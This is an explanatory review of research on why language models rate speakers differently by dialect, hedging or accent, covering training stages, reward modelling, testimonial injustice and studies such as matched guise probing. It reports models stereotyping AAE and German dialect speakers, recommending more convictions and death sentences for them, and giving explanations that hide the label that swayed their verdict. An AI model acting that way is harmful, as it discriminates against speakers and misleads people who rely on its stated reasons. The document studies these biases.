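# Why language models rate some speakers as less credible: gaps in training data and tuning on human feedback

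## How a language model comes to rate a speaker

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now use these models to rate job applicants, witnesses, patients and students from their words. The ratings can depend on what a person says and on their speech style, which is how they say it (dialect, hedging, directness, the order in which they tell events). Researchers disagree about why speech style affects these ratings. Some point to gaps or prejudice in the text the model learned from. Others point to the people whose judgments guide the later training, or to norms of fairness that the training instils.

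In an experiment with human listeners, the linguist Sharese King and two colleagues used two versions of an alibi, which are excerpted in King (2024), *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety*. In standard English, the variety that schools and publishers favour, a man says he woke up around nine on Saturday and stayed in bed until, "I think, nine thirty", and then says, "After that I went to the grocery store." In African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own regular grammatical rules, he woke up "'round nine", and the last sentence is "After that, I had went to the grocery store." The times and places are the same. Two texts with the same content but different speech styles form a matched pair. In other designs, the texts are identical and only the description of the speaker differs. The rating gap is the difference between a model's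 ratings of how believable the two speakers are.

### The stages of training

Developers first train a program on enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the word that actually came next. The result is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how little a base model resembles an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 supplied the name and then continued with unrelated dates and scraps of web pages. A base model does not rate speakers unless it is prompted to, but a researcher can obtain a rating by giving it an alibi followed by "The man who said this is" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "honest" and "lying".

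Those probabilities depend on which words appeared together in the training text. A representational gap is a shortage of a group's speech or reasoning style in that text relative to its use in the world. There is such a gap for AAE if the text contains little of it relative to how many people speak it, or contains it in song lyrics but hardly ever in careful accounts of a weekend. Prejudice is a separate problem, because a dialect can be common in the data but spoken mainly by characters the writers despise. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) argues that models pick up prejudice from web text and that uneven representation makes the damage worse.

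Developers next continue the word-prediction training on fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of example conversations and tasks that show an assistant answering well. If nearly all the users in these examples write standard English, a representational gap can open again. The credibility norms of the people who write the examples also start to matter at this stage. A credibility norm is a shared expectation of how a believable person talks or reasons, whether or not it is a reliable sign of truth. Anyone who writes a sample answer to "How convincing is this cover letter?" has to apply one.

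Developers next show raters a prompt with two or more answers from the model and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that instructions, culture and time pressure all shape these choices, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Raters judge the model's answers rather than speakers, but their ideas about who is credible can still affect how the model rates speakers in two ways. First, some prompts ask for an assessment of a person, and raters who find the AAE alibi less believable will tend to choose the answer that treats it with more suspicion. Second, if raters prefer answers in assured standard English, the model may learn to treat that style as a mark of good text and may apply the same standard when it grades other people's writing.

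A reward model turns the choices into numbers. It is a second model, usually a further-trained copy of the fine-tuned one, that gives any answer a single score. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives in full. In a shorter notation it reads:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $P(A \text{ beats } B)$ is the probability that the rater picks $A$. The reward model gives the answers scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). The fraction is the sigmoid function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on that difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the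 scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for truth or for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the absence of rater effects among the model's assumptions, which it says are often violated in practice. Suppose half the raters distrust AAE and pick the more suspicious of two answers 90% of the time, while the other half pick it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 60%, so the reward model learns to score the suspicious answer about 0.4 points higher, with no record that half the raters usually rejected it.

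The last step is feedback tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model directly from the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. This step adds no new human judgments and strengthens whatever patterns the earlier choices contained. The choice of prompts still matters, because if none are in African American English (AAE), the model's handling of AAE depends on the side effects of tuning on other prompts.

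Lambert describes this recipe as only one part of current practice. Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and they have moved away from human data towards feedback from other models. Human norms may still enter through that feedback, because a model that replaces a human rater also learned from people, if indirectly.

### Sounding credible and telling the truth

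Credibility is the degree to which a hearer considers a speaker's word worth believing, which can differ from whether the speaker is telling the truth. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework from psychology that separates the two by assigning each of a speaker's cues two numbers. The validity coefficient measures how strongly the cue is associated with actual lying, and the utilization coefficient measures how strongly it leads a judge to infer lying. For example, judges rely on averted gaze even though its validity may be zero. A credibility norm concerns utilization. "I had went" may weigh heavily with some listeners when a man says he went shopping, but it is hard to see how a past-tense form could bear on whether he did.

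People are bad at spotting lies. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* puts the usual success rate at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, and notes that people's confidence in their judgments is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

How much this matters for training depends on what developers want from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs a rater might have: to extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, to supply evidence about some fact, or to decide with the authority of a representative sample of the public. If raters are there to supply evidence about whether a speaker is truthful, 54% accuracy is a poor start. Pooling their judgments can help, since a majority of 101 raters who are each right 54% of the time, and who err independently, would be right about 79% of the time. But raters who share a credibility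 norm do not err independently, so adding more of them does not remove the norm's effect. If raters speak for the public, developers are including the public's credibility norms by design, whether or not those norms are accurate. Coyne complains that developers rarely make clear which of these jobs they have in mind.

### What a hearer owes a speaker

In 2007, the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the name "testimonial injustice" to the wrong a hearer commits when prejudice against a speaker's social group leads the hearer to give her less credibility than the evidence supports. On Fricker's account, the hearer's duty is simply to match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

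Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that a hearer can match a speaker's credibility to the evidence and still wrong the speaker. In one case, male scientists judge their women colleagues exactly as the evidence warrants but overrate themselves, so the women still go unheard. Lackey proposes a Wide Norm, which requires hearers to judge the credibility of all the relevant people correctly, including their own, and to consider the evidence they should have as well as the evidence they do have. Fricker had resisted the comparative part, arguing that credibility is not generally scarce and so people don't compete for it. Lackey replies that it becomes scarce whenever two people give accounts that cannot both be honest, or when only a few people can count as experts. Ranking job applicants seems to be another such case.

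An auditor would look for different things under the two accounts. Suppose a model rates the AAE alibi correctly but the standard English one too generously. This wrongs the AAE speaker under the Wide Norm but not under Fricker's, and a matched pair would reveal it. The accounts also differ when a model underrates AAE speakers only because its training data included few of them. In a sense, the model's rating matches the available evidence, but under the Wide Norm that is no defence if developers should have gathered more.

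Lackey raises a further case, in which the men never form a view of the women's reliability because they have no intention of relying on what the women say. Lackey thinks such failures arguably do more harm than low ratings. A model fails in a similar way when it declines to assess a speaker's reliability and then gives the speaker's report no weight.

### What human listeners bring

For the alibi experiment in *Dialect on Trial*, King and colleagues (2022) had a 32-year-old African American professor record the two-minute account in both dialects. The 116 undergraduates who took part each heard one version, chosen at random, and knew nothing else about him. Students who heard the AAE version were more likely to think he was Black, and they judged him less educated and more likely to be involved in a gang. Their ratings of his credibility and trustworthiness did not differ from the other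 group's.

That null result suggests that listeners don't simply disbelieve AAE. In a follow-up, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) told half of their listeners that the recording was an alibi, and found that the AAE speaker was judged to have worse character and a greater criminal propensity. Kurinec and Weaver's (2019) mock jurors rated AAE speakers less professional and less educated, but when the case favoured the prosecution, they found the standard English defendant less credible than the AAE defendant. The dialect therefore affects guesses about a speaker's background fairly consistently, while its effect on whether listeners believe the speaker is much less settled.

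The evidence on autistic speakers is firmer. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults answering questions about an envelope with $20 in it. All 59 truthfully denied taking the money. Of the 1,410 adults who each watched one video, 713 rated truthfulness and 697 rated credibility. The autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher than the non-autistic speakers on perceived deception, on a scale from 2 to 12 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33), and 2.49 points lower on competence, on a scale from 5 to 35.

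Lim and colleagues had expected behaviours such as averted gaze and fidgeting to explain the deception gap, but those they could test did not. They then asked viewers to suppose the person was autistic and rate them again. The gap shrank to 0.20, small enough to be due to chance, though some viewers may have guessed the purpose of the second question. Viewers were responding to faces and voices as well as words, so the numbers do not apply directly to a model that reads a transcript.

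Speaking differently from the adult native norm does not always make a speaker less credible. In *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age*, Truong and Weber (2024) played German trivia statements, such as "an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", to native listeners, who rated each from 0 (definitely false) to 14 (definitely true). Twenty-seven listeners gave native children an average of 6.7 and native adults 6.3. A separate group of 49 listeners heard the same native children alongside adults who spoke German as a second language, and rated both sets of speakers 5.9 on average. A difference of 0.4 from 27 listeners is weak evidence, and Truong and Weber did not directly compare second-language adults with native adults. In earlier work, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that listeners believed statements less when they were spoken in a foreign accent, and later researchers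 have variously found the same effect, no difference, or the reverse.

Truong and Weber weigh three explanations. Unfamiliar speech may be harder to process and so seem less true. Listeners may hold attitudes towards the speaker's group. Or they may make allowances for people they think are less fluent, which would explain why readers in one study more readily believed written statements that had a non-native speaker's name attached. The dispute about models involves similar explanations, namely missing data, prejudice and learned fairness, respectively.

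### When a rating gap counts as a bias

A rating gap is a bias when the content is equal and the speakers are equally reliable. King's alibi meets both conditions because the same man tells the same story twice. Ordinary speech often doesn't meet them. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, Bagnall, Cadman and colleagues (2023) put 32 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults through a virtual burglary scenario and a mock police interview. The innocent autistic suspects gave fewer details that would support their innocence. Raters may score such an account lower because of its content, so a raw difference between groups cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of style.

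Even in a good matched pair, a reader can misunderstand one version of the story. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) reports a test in which certified court transcribers in Philadelphia transcribed 59.5% of AAE utterances accurately and paraphrased only 33% correctly. A reader who takes "had went" for a past perfect may put the events in the wrong order and give the story a lower rating because it seems muddled. The resulting gap in ratings is still a bias, because the two stories were the same, but it comes from misunderstanding and may need a different remedy.

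Bias against hedging is harder to test for than bias against dialect. Both versions of the alibi contain "I think" before "nine thirty". Deleting it from one would leave two different claims, because the man who says "I think" has claimed less. If hedged claims turn out wrong more often than unhedged ones, rating them lower is accurate. We therefore need to know how often each kind of claim proves true before calling a model biased against hedged speech.

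## Same content, different speech: what the ratings show

King's two alibis are an example of the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists have used since at least 1960. Listeners hear the same speaker in two languages or dialects and judge what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, and most later studies of dialect start from their results.

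### How matched guise probing works

Matched guise probing uses pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English. In one pair, the AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the standard English tweet begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt of the form *A person who says "..." tends to be*, which never mentions race, and record the probability the model gives each adjective on a list as the next word. They then compare the probabilities for the two tweets.

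In the study's longer preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the score of an adjective $x$ is:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the prompt with the AAE tweet from pair $i$, $s_i$ is the same prompt with the standard English tweet, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE tweet and 1% after the standard English tweet, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Equal probabilities contribute zero, and a negative score means the model associates the adjective more with standard English. A word the model uses often gets no advantage, because its general frequency raises both probabilities alike. Small changes in a prompt can shift the probabilities, so the researchers averaged over nine wordings.

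They had 2,019 of these pairs. They also ran the test on unrelated AAE and standard English tweets, reasoning that real applicants' posts differ in content as well as dialect. The main figures average the results from both sets, so they don't come from matched pairs alone.

The pairs have flaws. One translates "I'm finna go to sleep" as "I am finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". The AAE tweets also contain informal spellings such as "cus", which the translations standardize. A model could be responding to some of these differences rather than to AAE grammar.

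### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their 37 adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. They also used a follow-up from 2012.

The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Participants in studies from 1933 and 1951 also had these three words in their top five for African Americans. The models' associations matched the 1933 answers most closely, and the agreement fell with each later study until it was close to chance for 2012. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The smallest version of T5 was an exception, with "faithful" and "loyal" in its top five.

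The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs with the weakest links to AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among those with the strongest. Across all models, jobs with a stronger link to AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5, which connected AAE with music and entertainment, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, all the models assigned AAE speakers a lower IQ.

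For the imaginary trials, the prompt described a man (or a woman, or "they") accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the defendant's words, and ended with "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after correcting for how probable each word was without the tweet. A second prompt described a defendant who had committed first-degree murder and asked for a sentence of life or death. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so the model's only evidence was how the person wrote.

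| | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard English | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all texts | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| All models, matched pairs only | 67.6% | 59.1% | 27.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

(T5 took no part in the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks the two verdict words.)

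The gap in convictions is wider in the matched pairs than in the overall figures, so differences in subject matter can't explain it. GPT-4's gap of 14.5 points is more than twice the overall gap. Some versions don't fit this pattern. The largest version of GPT-2 convicted speakers of both dialects at almost the same rate, and one small version each of RoBERTa and T5 gave more death sentences to speakers of standard English.

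These models are old. The newest is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and several are small enough to run on a laptop. The figures show that the effect existed, but they are a poor guide to its size in the models people use in late 2026.

### Dialect or just unfamiliar text?

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain their findings for AAE. They had run the same test on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on standard English text with random errors added.

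They also tested eight features of AAE grammar and spelling individually, including "ain't", the habitual "be" and the missing "is" or "are". Each feature evoked the old stereotypes on its own, though some did so much more than others. They measured this by "stereotype strength", the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the rest.

Another experiment used software to insert AAE grammar into sentences from a standard collection of American English texts. In GPT-3.5, stereotype strength was 0.174 for sentences with at least three AAE features and 0.072 for sentences with only one. The other three models in this experiment showed the same pattern. Because the software changed only the grammar, these differences can't come from bad translations or stray spellings, as they could with the tweet pairs.

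In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for German, using newer models. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German versions that a native speaker had checked. They then showed each pair to ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with one passage attributed to "Writer A" and the other to "Writer B". In an association task, the model assigned adjectives to the two writers. In a decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which one should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

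The scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the model always makes the choice that fits the human stereotype of dialect speakers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 when it matched writers to jobs for more or less educated people, which means it made the stereotypical match about 95% of the time. In the decision task, only three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of cue showed no significant bias.

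These numbers aren't comparable with the much smaller difference of a few points in the trials, because the studies had different designs. In Bui and colleagues' study, the models saw both writers at once and had to give each a different job, so even a slight preference would produce a very high score if it was consistent. An employer who rated each applicant separately might see a much smaller gap.

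To test whether the models respond negatively to errors in general, the researchers changed about half the words in the standard German passages by adding typing mistakes or swapping, dropping and inserting words. The models' associations with real dialect were mostly stronger than their associations with the damaged text. The exception was friendliness, the only favourable trait in the study. German listeners tend to find dialect speakers friendlier. The models' choices in the decision task matched this view, but in the association task, which used the same passages, most of the significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendliness.

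### Model size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better but showed stronger stereotypes. From the smallest version of T5 to the largest, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on AAE tweets fell from 89 to 21, while stereotype strength rose from almost zero (0.005) to 0.113. Bui and colleagues found something similar for German. In the decision task, they compared how larger and smaller models from the same family reacted to dialect text. The larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

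Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, a base model, with its successor, GPT-3.5, which was tuned on human feedback. In a covert test, they gave both models tweets in AAE and standard English. In an overt test, they had the models complete sentences such as "A person who is black tends to be".

| Stereotype strength | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (the prompt names a race) | 0.135 | −0.119 |
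| Covert (the prompt contains a tweet) | 0.153 | 0.187 |

GPT-3's overt associations with Black people included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic", but the covert associations stayed negative. The small rise in the covert row could easily be chance, so human feedback made no detectable difference to dialect prejudice. With only nine prompts per model, the comparison could also have missed a moderate change in either direction. The two models probably differ by more than feedback tuning, because developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers first.

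### When the model reads a label instead

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated favorable descriptions of people identified as Black but unfavorable ones of people who wrote in AAE. The German results show that labels can also trigger bias. Bui and colleagues repeated all their tests without the passages, telling the model only that one writer "writes in Bavarian German dialect", for example, and the other in standard German. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between the label and the passages showed a significant difference, and in 88% of those the label produced more bias.

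The two findings are compatible because one label names a race and the other a way of writing. Bui and colleagues point out that developers' safety work tends to focus on problems such as racism and sexism and overlook dialect. If so, a model may have learned to be careful with the word "Black" but not with "Bavarian".

Results for labels describing other traits fit this idea fairly well. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to choose the better of two texts and explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added an invented label after each text, saying, for instance, that its author was old or young. They then swapped the labels and counted how often the model's choice changed with them.

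All six models tended to favor the "old" author. On the stories, swapping the labels changed how often the first text won by 29 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Seven points is a net change of only seven verdicts out of 100, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The models never mentioned age when explaining their choice of story, and they mentioned it in at most 8% of their explanations on the factual questions. Education labels had larger effects, up to 74 points in one model, but swapping "male" and "female" or "Black" and "White" produced only small shifts in no consistent direction.

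Explanations can also cite a trait that has little effect on the verdict. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnic labels barely changed its verdicts. An auditor who read only the explanations would have focused on ethnicity and missed the effect of age.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between dialect and stated identity in recent models. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, using one sentence each time. In some prompts, the user first said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, he said nothing about himself but made the request in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), Singaporean English or standard English.

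Gemma failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. When the request was written in African American English (AAE) instead, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. Qwen never refused. Completions for AAE users were slightly more negative in tone than those for users who said they were Black. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

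Hofmann and colleagues' results might lead one to expect the opposite, since here the speaker of AAE does *better* than the person who says he is Black. But Haq and Saldías measured how well a model serves a user, not how it rates him. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, the model sidestepped the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. That might be caution, or the model might have taken an unfinished sentence for a mistake. The dialect prompts had only one line of dialect, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help, and also left out the sentence about being a sales executive. So it's hard to be sure that the change from label to dialect made the difference.

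### How models answer people who write differently

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected around 50 informal messages that real users had written in each of ten varieties of English, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. When the researchers told the models to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4's replies seemed warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but they contained 18% more stereotyping.

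GPT-3.5's replies also shifted towards standard English. They kept 78% of the distinctive features in the American messages and 72% of those in the British ones, but only 16% for Indian English, 3% for AAE and 2% for Jamaican English. Among the eight non-standard varieties, the replies kept more features of those with more potential speakers.

The American messages came from Reddit, the AAE ones from Twitter and the Singaporean ones from text messages. They weren't matched pairs, so some of the difference in the replies may reflect what people were writing about. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date.

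Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, from 1,396 people who had also given their age, gender, ethnicity and so on. They placed each conversation before a new question and gave the whole thing to Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The question was always the same whoever had written the earlier conversation, and its correct answer did not depend on who was asking. The results went in many directions:

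- **Medicine:** Both models were more likely to tell most non-White users to seek medical help for the same symptoms, but less likely to tell older users to do so.
- **Law:** Qwen3 gave Black users answers that favoured their side of a dispute more often than it did White users. Llama3 did the same for women compared with men.
- **Politics:** Women and Hispanic users got more liberal answers to factual questions, and Black and older users got more conservative ones.
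- **Benefits:** Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for a government benefit.
- **Salaries:** Both models suggested lower starting pay for non-White users, and Llama3 suggested higher pay for women. The largest average difference was just over $400.

In some areas, the models changed their answers to more than half the questions when the user was Black rather than White, or female rather than male. Only about 5% of questions would pass the researchers' test by chance. On the medical and political questions, the two models tended to lean the same way for the same groups. But on the legal questions, the groups that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other.

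It's much less clear that speech style caused any of this. The users talked about different things, and some may simply have told the chatbot who they were. Kearney and colleagues did not separate these possible causes because they wanted to study ordinary use. Most of the Black users in the data were from Africa, so the results for them may not apply to African Americans.

### Hedging and accent

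*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of hedging in simulated job interviews. It pairs each of 100 questions for software engineers with two answers that have the same technical content, one stated plainly and the other hedged with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems". Seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale, and all seven rated the confident version higher. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, which is about 20% lower. The abstract gives the penalty as 25.6%, which is roughly the difference as a share of the hedged score.

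The models' written comments changed as well. Llama 70B's comments described the candidate as having at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 interviews with confident answers and in 2 of 11 with hedged answers, although the technical content was the same.

Part of the lower mark may be fair rather than biased, because a hedged answer claims less, as with the "I think" in King's alibi. But the researchers tried to use hedges that would sound like a manner of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge, and a drop of two thirds of a point on a five-point scale seems like a lot for a few softening phrases.

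Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a marker of gender. They cite job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32, a difference of about 9%. With a difference that small, even a heavy penalty for hedging would create only a small gap between women's and men's scores. The penalty would matter more for anyone who hedges a lot.

Models that take in sound can react to accent as well as to words. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six English accents, each in a male and a female voice. Three speech models gave 2,880 replies. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the replies with no information about the accent.

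When the researchers pooled the ratings, accent had no significant effect on helpfulness (p = 0.33). But when Gemini compared replies side by side, those to Eastern European speakers lost 192 comparisons and won 142, excluding ties. Eighteen human raters confirmed that these replies were less helpful than replies to American speakers, and found the same for replies to Chinese speakers. The less helpful replies were shorter and vaguer, but about as polite as the others.

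The speech models named accents correctly 19% of the time, barely better than the 17% expected from random guessing, and they answered "American" 95% of the time. So they may treat accents differently without being able to identify them, but the differences in their replies could have other causes. Each accent had only one voice per gender, so it's unclear whether the models responded to the accent or to that particular voice. One of the three, LFM2-Audio, also made far more errors when transcribing the Eastern European voices than the British ones, so some of its vague replies may have come from mishearing the question.

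### What varies, and what the scores measure

| Study | What differed | Same content? | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | AAE or standard English | In the matched pairs | Traits, jobs and verdicts |
| Bui and colleagues | German dialect, or its name | Yes | Traits and recommendations |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Label for the author | Yes | Which text is better |
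| Haq and Saldías | Stated identity, or a line of dialect | Yes | Whether and how the model did the task |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Variety of English | No | Quality of replies |
| Kearney and colleagues | The user's earlier conversation | Only in the final question | Advice and suggested salaries |
| Kharchenko and colleagues | Hedging | Nearly | Interview scores and competence |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Accent and voice | Yes | Helpfulness of replies |

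The rating gap varies from case to case, and any explanation has to account for that. Its direction is fairly stable for AAE in the older models and for education in the German study, where dialect speakers are nearly always rated worse, but it varies for friendliness and for the advice that models give to different groups of users. Its size ranges from a $400 difference in salary to an almost perfect sorting of dialect writers into less educated jobs, though much of that range probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The gap also depends sometimes on speech and sometimes on a label. Naming a race made the older models more complimentary, while naming a German dialect made newer ones harsher than the dialect itself did.

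None of the eight studies gave a model someone's account of events and asked how far to believe it. Hofmann and colleagues came closest. Their list of adjectives included "honest", but their main analysis covers the five adjectives most strongly linked to AAE, and "honest" was not among them for any model. "Suspicious" came first for GPT-4, but it can describe either someone who distrusts others or someone whom others distrust. The conviction test is about guilt, but the defendants' tweets contained no denials, so the model had no statement to believe or disbelieve.

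The studies show that speech style affects judgments of competence, social standing and character, but it is uncertain whether it also affects credibility. King's students thought the AAE speaker was less educated but found his alibi just as credible. A model might make the same distinction, or it might not. Speech style seems most likely to affect credibility when a speaker's claims depend on expertise, as in a technical interview, and least likely when they concern where he was on Saturday morning.

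## The view that the training data cause the distortion

One explanation for the rating gap is that the training text contains few examples of some speech styles, such as AAE, so language models predict those styles badly. On this view, a model's internal representation of such speech (the numbers it computes as it processes the words) captures the content less well than it would for standard English. The model then rates the speaker lower, either because it has missed part of what the speaker said or because it treats text it predicts badly as worse text.

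On this view, gaps in training data can lower a group's credibility ratings even if nobody wrote anything hostile about the group and the raters who guide feedback tuning did nothing wrong. The gaps could also explain low ratings for styles with no obvious history of prejudice against them, such as telling a story in an unusual order. There is good evidence that African American English is scarce in training text and that models predict it badly, but much weaker evidence that this lowers anyone's rating.

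### How much AAE the corpora contain

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted AAE documents in 12 open collections of text meant for training base models. They used a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets in 2016, and counted every document for which AAE was the most probable label. Five of their results show the spread:

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled AAE |
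|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (estimated from a sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

Haq and Saldías take their range of 0.007% to 0.18% from this audit. The range leaves out FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of only educational pages that Deas and colleagues included as a baseline. The C4 figure matches a 2021 estimate by Dodge and colleagues, which *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) cites as one of the few available at the time.

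The counts are rough. Three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had flagged in C4. They found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had given a 50% to 60% probability of AAE, but in only 23% of those with a probability above 90%. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE in C4 could therefore be less than half the reported share, although the classifier presumably also misses some AAE, such as a few lines of dialogue in a long page of standard English.

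These counts must be compared with how much people use AAE to show the size of the representational gap. Khanna and Li (2025) make this comparison for 7,613 whole languages in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*. They give each language one score for its strength in the world, based on its number of speakers and how far parents still pass it on, and another for its online presence, then subtract the first from the second. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online presence, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence.

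There seems to be no such score for dialects. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, put the number of AAE speakers at around 33 million, about a tenth of the US population. Even 0.18% is tiny by comparison. But many people who speak AAE write standard English, and a web corpus can only contain what people write, so the gap is smaller if we compare the corpora with AAE writing than if we compare them with speech. Speech seems the better comparison for witness statements and interview transcripts.

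Filtering makes the shortage worse. C4 excludes any page that contains a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues found that this step cut the number of documents labelled AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than standard English ones. Most of the filters treated transcripts of AAE conversations better than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

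The AAE that survives is often a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 share long runs of words with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these doubtful texts came from companies' social media accounts, and most didn't look human-written. The training data therefore contain few examples of AAE speakers giving a careful account of anything.

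### What the fine-tuning data contain

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of AAE in fine-tuning data. The closest thing is an audit of American and British English, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Nayeem and Rafiei looked for 1,813 pairs of spelling and vocabulary variants in 21 public datasets that developers use for example conversations, human preferences and safety training. Of the 28.9 million occurrences they found, 76% were American, and American variants outnumbered British ones in every dataset. The American share was 76% in the main group of instruction examples, about 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety, and 87% in one category of safety data.

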